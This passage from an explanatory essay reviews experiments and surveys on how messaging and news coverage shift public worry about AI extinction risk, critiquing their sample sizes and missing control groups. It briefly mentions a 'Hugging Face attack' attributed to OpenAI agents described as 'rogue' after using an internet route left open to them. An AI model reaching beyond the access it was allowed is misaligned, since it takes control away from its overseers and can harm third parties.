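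Some campaigners who fear extinction have decided to talk about present harms instead. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction mobilised people the least in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the strongest themes. The team, mostly from advocacy groups, suggests that people avoid thinking about death and engage more readily with dangers they can relate to their own lives. It hopes that public pressure over everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce the larger risks. If this works, attention to present harms will help the campaign against extinction, and the two causes will compete less than the distraction argument assumes.

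Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends combining warnings about current and future harms. The consultancy recorded how focus groups reacted to messages in July and August 2026. It found that the most persuasive case for safety rules began with current problems such as jobs and privacy, moved on to the Hugging Face attack and ended with future catastrophe. Campaigners would need to test this finding further, because focus groups are small and Engagious did not compare randomly chosen audiences to measure the effect.

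### A talk at Harvard

On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then answered questions and counterarguments from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for 35 minutes before taking audience questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the same survey before and after the event. Soares and Kestin report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk.

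The audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. These figures assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded", a condition that probably pushed them up. Most people (54 of the 89) did not change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The people who had known least about the subject moved most:

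| Familiarity before the talk | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The table omits one person who had heard nothing about it before.)

The groups had given similar estimates beforehand, so greater initial worry does not explain why the experts' views changed little. The experts may have heard the arguments before or been better at spotting weaknesses. Field also found that short readings hardly changed experts' opinions. But the groups were tiny. The 60% of near-newcomers who became more worried were nine people, and the 20% of experts who became less worried were two, both self-described experts.

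Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most. Kestin and Soares consider this consistent with people updating their beliefs, but an hour of persuasive talk could make people more confident but no more accurate.

Without a control group, the survey cannot show how much of the change was due to the arguments. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. The organisers could have reduced this problem by randomly assigning half the audience to hear a talk on another subject and then answer the same questions. The results also leave out 40 people who answered only the first survey. If people who found Soares unconvincing were less likely to answer the second, the results overstate how much he changed the audience's views.

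The audience was not representative, and a control group would not have changed that. People who choose to attend an evening talk with that title may be unusually open to its argument, or they may already be so worried that it could add little. The results therefore don't show how a typical newspaper reader would react to the same talk.

### Real news items

Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* describes a similar before-and-after study that used published articles and videos. In April 2023 the group, which tries to raise awareness of existential risks, showed each of seven items to 50 Americans. Average estimates of the chance of human extinction rose by 4 to 11 points. The largest increase followed a *Time* article by Yudkowsky.

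The researchers also asked people to name three events that could cause extinction, before and after seeing a news item. Of those who read *The Economist*, 52% added AI to their list or moved it higher, compared with about 30% for two Fox News items. This may show only that people remembered reading about extinction from AI a few minutes earlier. The researchers attribute the gap to greater trust in *The Economist*, but the items also differed in content, and with 50 people in each group, a 22-point gap is barely larger than chance could produce.

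The most useful figures were collected before participants read anything. In December 2022, 6.9% of participants named AI among their three events without prompting, and in April 2023, 12.3% did. The group reports this as growth of 178%, but the correct figure is 78%. ChatGPT and the coverage of it may have caused the rise, though this comparison has the same weakness as any poll.

### Frames and wording

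Researchers had started testing the effect of AI news well before ChatGPT. For a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) edited a *New York Times* article about software that recognises emotions into four versions, which stressed social progress, danger, both or neither. The danger version described a fairly mild harm, insurers raising fees for depressed customers, rather than machines killing people.

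The two frames had almost no effect on the 176 students who took part. The only significant result was that the frames together produced more positive emotions than their separate effects would predict. Obozintsev tested three effects on each of twelve outcomes, and 36 tests at the usual threshold would produce about two significant results by chance alone. This single result is therefore no evidence for the thesis's suggestion that praising a technology while addressing people's fears may be a good way to make them feel positive about it.

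Newer experiments are larger, but their effects are still modest. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) gave 862 Germans an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. Readers trusted AI more when the article stressed progress than when it stressed risk. No version was neutral, so the progress frame may have raised trust, the risk frame may have lowered it, or both. Describing the chatbot in machine-like terms, such as precision and objectivity, also increased trust, perhaps because those terms are positive.

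Critics of AI coverage often object to language that describes machines as if they had minds. Ball complains that calling OpenAI's agents "rogue" after the Hugging Face attack misdirects responsibility, because the company had left them a route to the internet. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such language affects readers. In the experiment, 718 Americans received packets with seven or eight pages of explanatory articles about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy. Half the packets described the systems in human terms. For example, one said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

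The wording made little or no difference. When the results for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including how much people blamed the AI, its developer and its user. The result for the remaining measure, whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive. This counts against the idea that a few humanising verbs immediately mislead readers about who is responsible. But the finding may not apply to more alarming coverage, because "think" is a much milder word than "rogue" and the articles explained a technology instead of reporting an attack.

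Another 97 people read a packet of articles about catastrophic risk, which the team called "Doomsday". Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence for the first change is very strong, since the data were more than 147,000 times as likely if opinion had changed as if it had not. The second change is less certain because the questions about testing were different before and after. The results were inconclusive on whether reading the articles changed people's views about humans losing control of AI.

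### Expert opinion and counterarguments

News stories often support a warning by citing experts. In AI Impacts' informal poll, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, citing experts was the least effective argument tested. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument and estimated again. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

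A reader of the post offered a plausible explanation for why the argument from expert opinion failed. The argument cited expert estimates of extinction risk such as 5%, but participants' own estimates had started at a median of 11% and an average of 24%. Someone who had said 20% would have learned that experts were less worried. A headline about a 5% risk could reassure such readers even if its author meant to alarm them.

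Counterarguments seemed to matter more. In a first round of 40 people, AI Impacts listed objections beneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. Once it removed the objections, estimates rose slightly on average. The rounds were small and differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that readers who see both sides may come away less worried than before. Many responses were also hard to interpret. One participant found an argument fairly compelling and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Participants rated a dummy argument, that AI might contribute a lot to music production, the third most compelling.

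*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for beneficial uses of AI. Experts have no such consensus on extinction, and none of these studies tested how readers respond when they learn that estimates of the risk range from under 1% to 25%. They also did not test whether a correction, such as the notice that the Air Force's drone test never took place, undoes the effect of the original story.

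### One session and weeks of news

All of these studies measured opinions during or soon after a single session, so none can show whether an effect lasts until the next day. This matters a great deal for judging real coverage. Suppose that one alarming story a week raises a reader's worry by 0.25 points, about the effect that Hoes and Gilardi found, and that a fixed share of the accumulated worry fades before the next story. The total levels off when each new story only replaces what has faded:

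0.25 ÷ share that fades each week

If 90% of the effect fades between stories, worry never rises more than about 0.28 points above its starting level, little more than the effect of a single story. If only 10% fades, worry levels off 2.5 points higher, a very large change on a five-point scale. These fading rates are invented, and people would probably react less to the tenth story than to the first. Still, the same experimental result could fit either a very small or a very large effect of coverage on opinion, depending on how much fades.

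Weeks of heavy coverage also differ in kind from a survey. *The guarded engagement loop* describes a theory in which news media act as "amplification stations" that pass on and magnify signals of danger. In September 2026 people heard about Coxon from friends, politicians and a pop singer as well as from reporters, and each source may have made the warning seem more credible. They also heard rebuttals, which most of these experiments left out.

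Experiments could also overstate the effect of news, because participants have to read items they might otherwise scroll past. They could instead understate it, because the control group has been reading the news for years. By 2024, many people in Hoes and Gilardi's control group had probably already seen headlines about extinction, which would limit the effect of seeing five more.

By the autumn of 2026, it would have been hard to find a control group of Americans who had heard nothing about AI danger. Researchers could instead pay a randomly chosen half of their volunteers to avoid AI news for a month and then compare the two halves, though the volunteers avoiding the news would still hear about it from friends.
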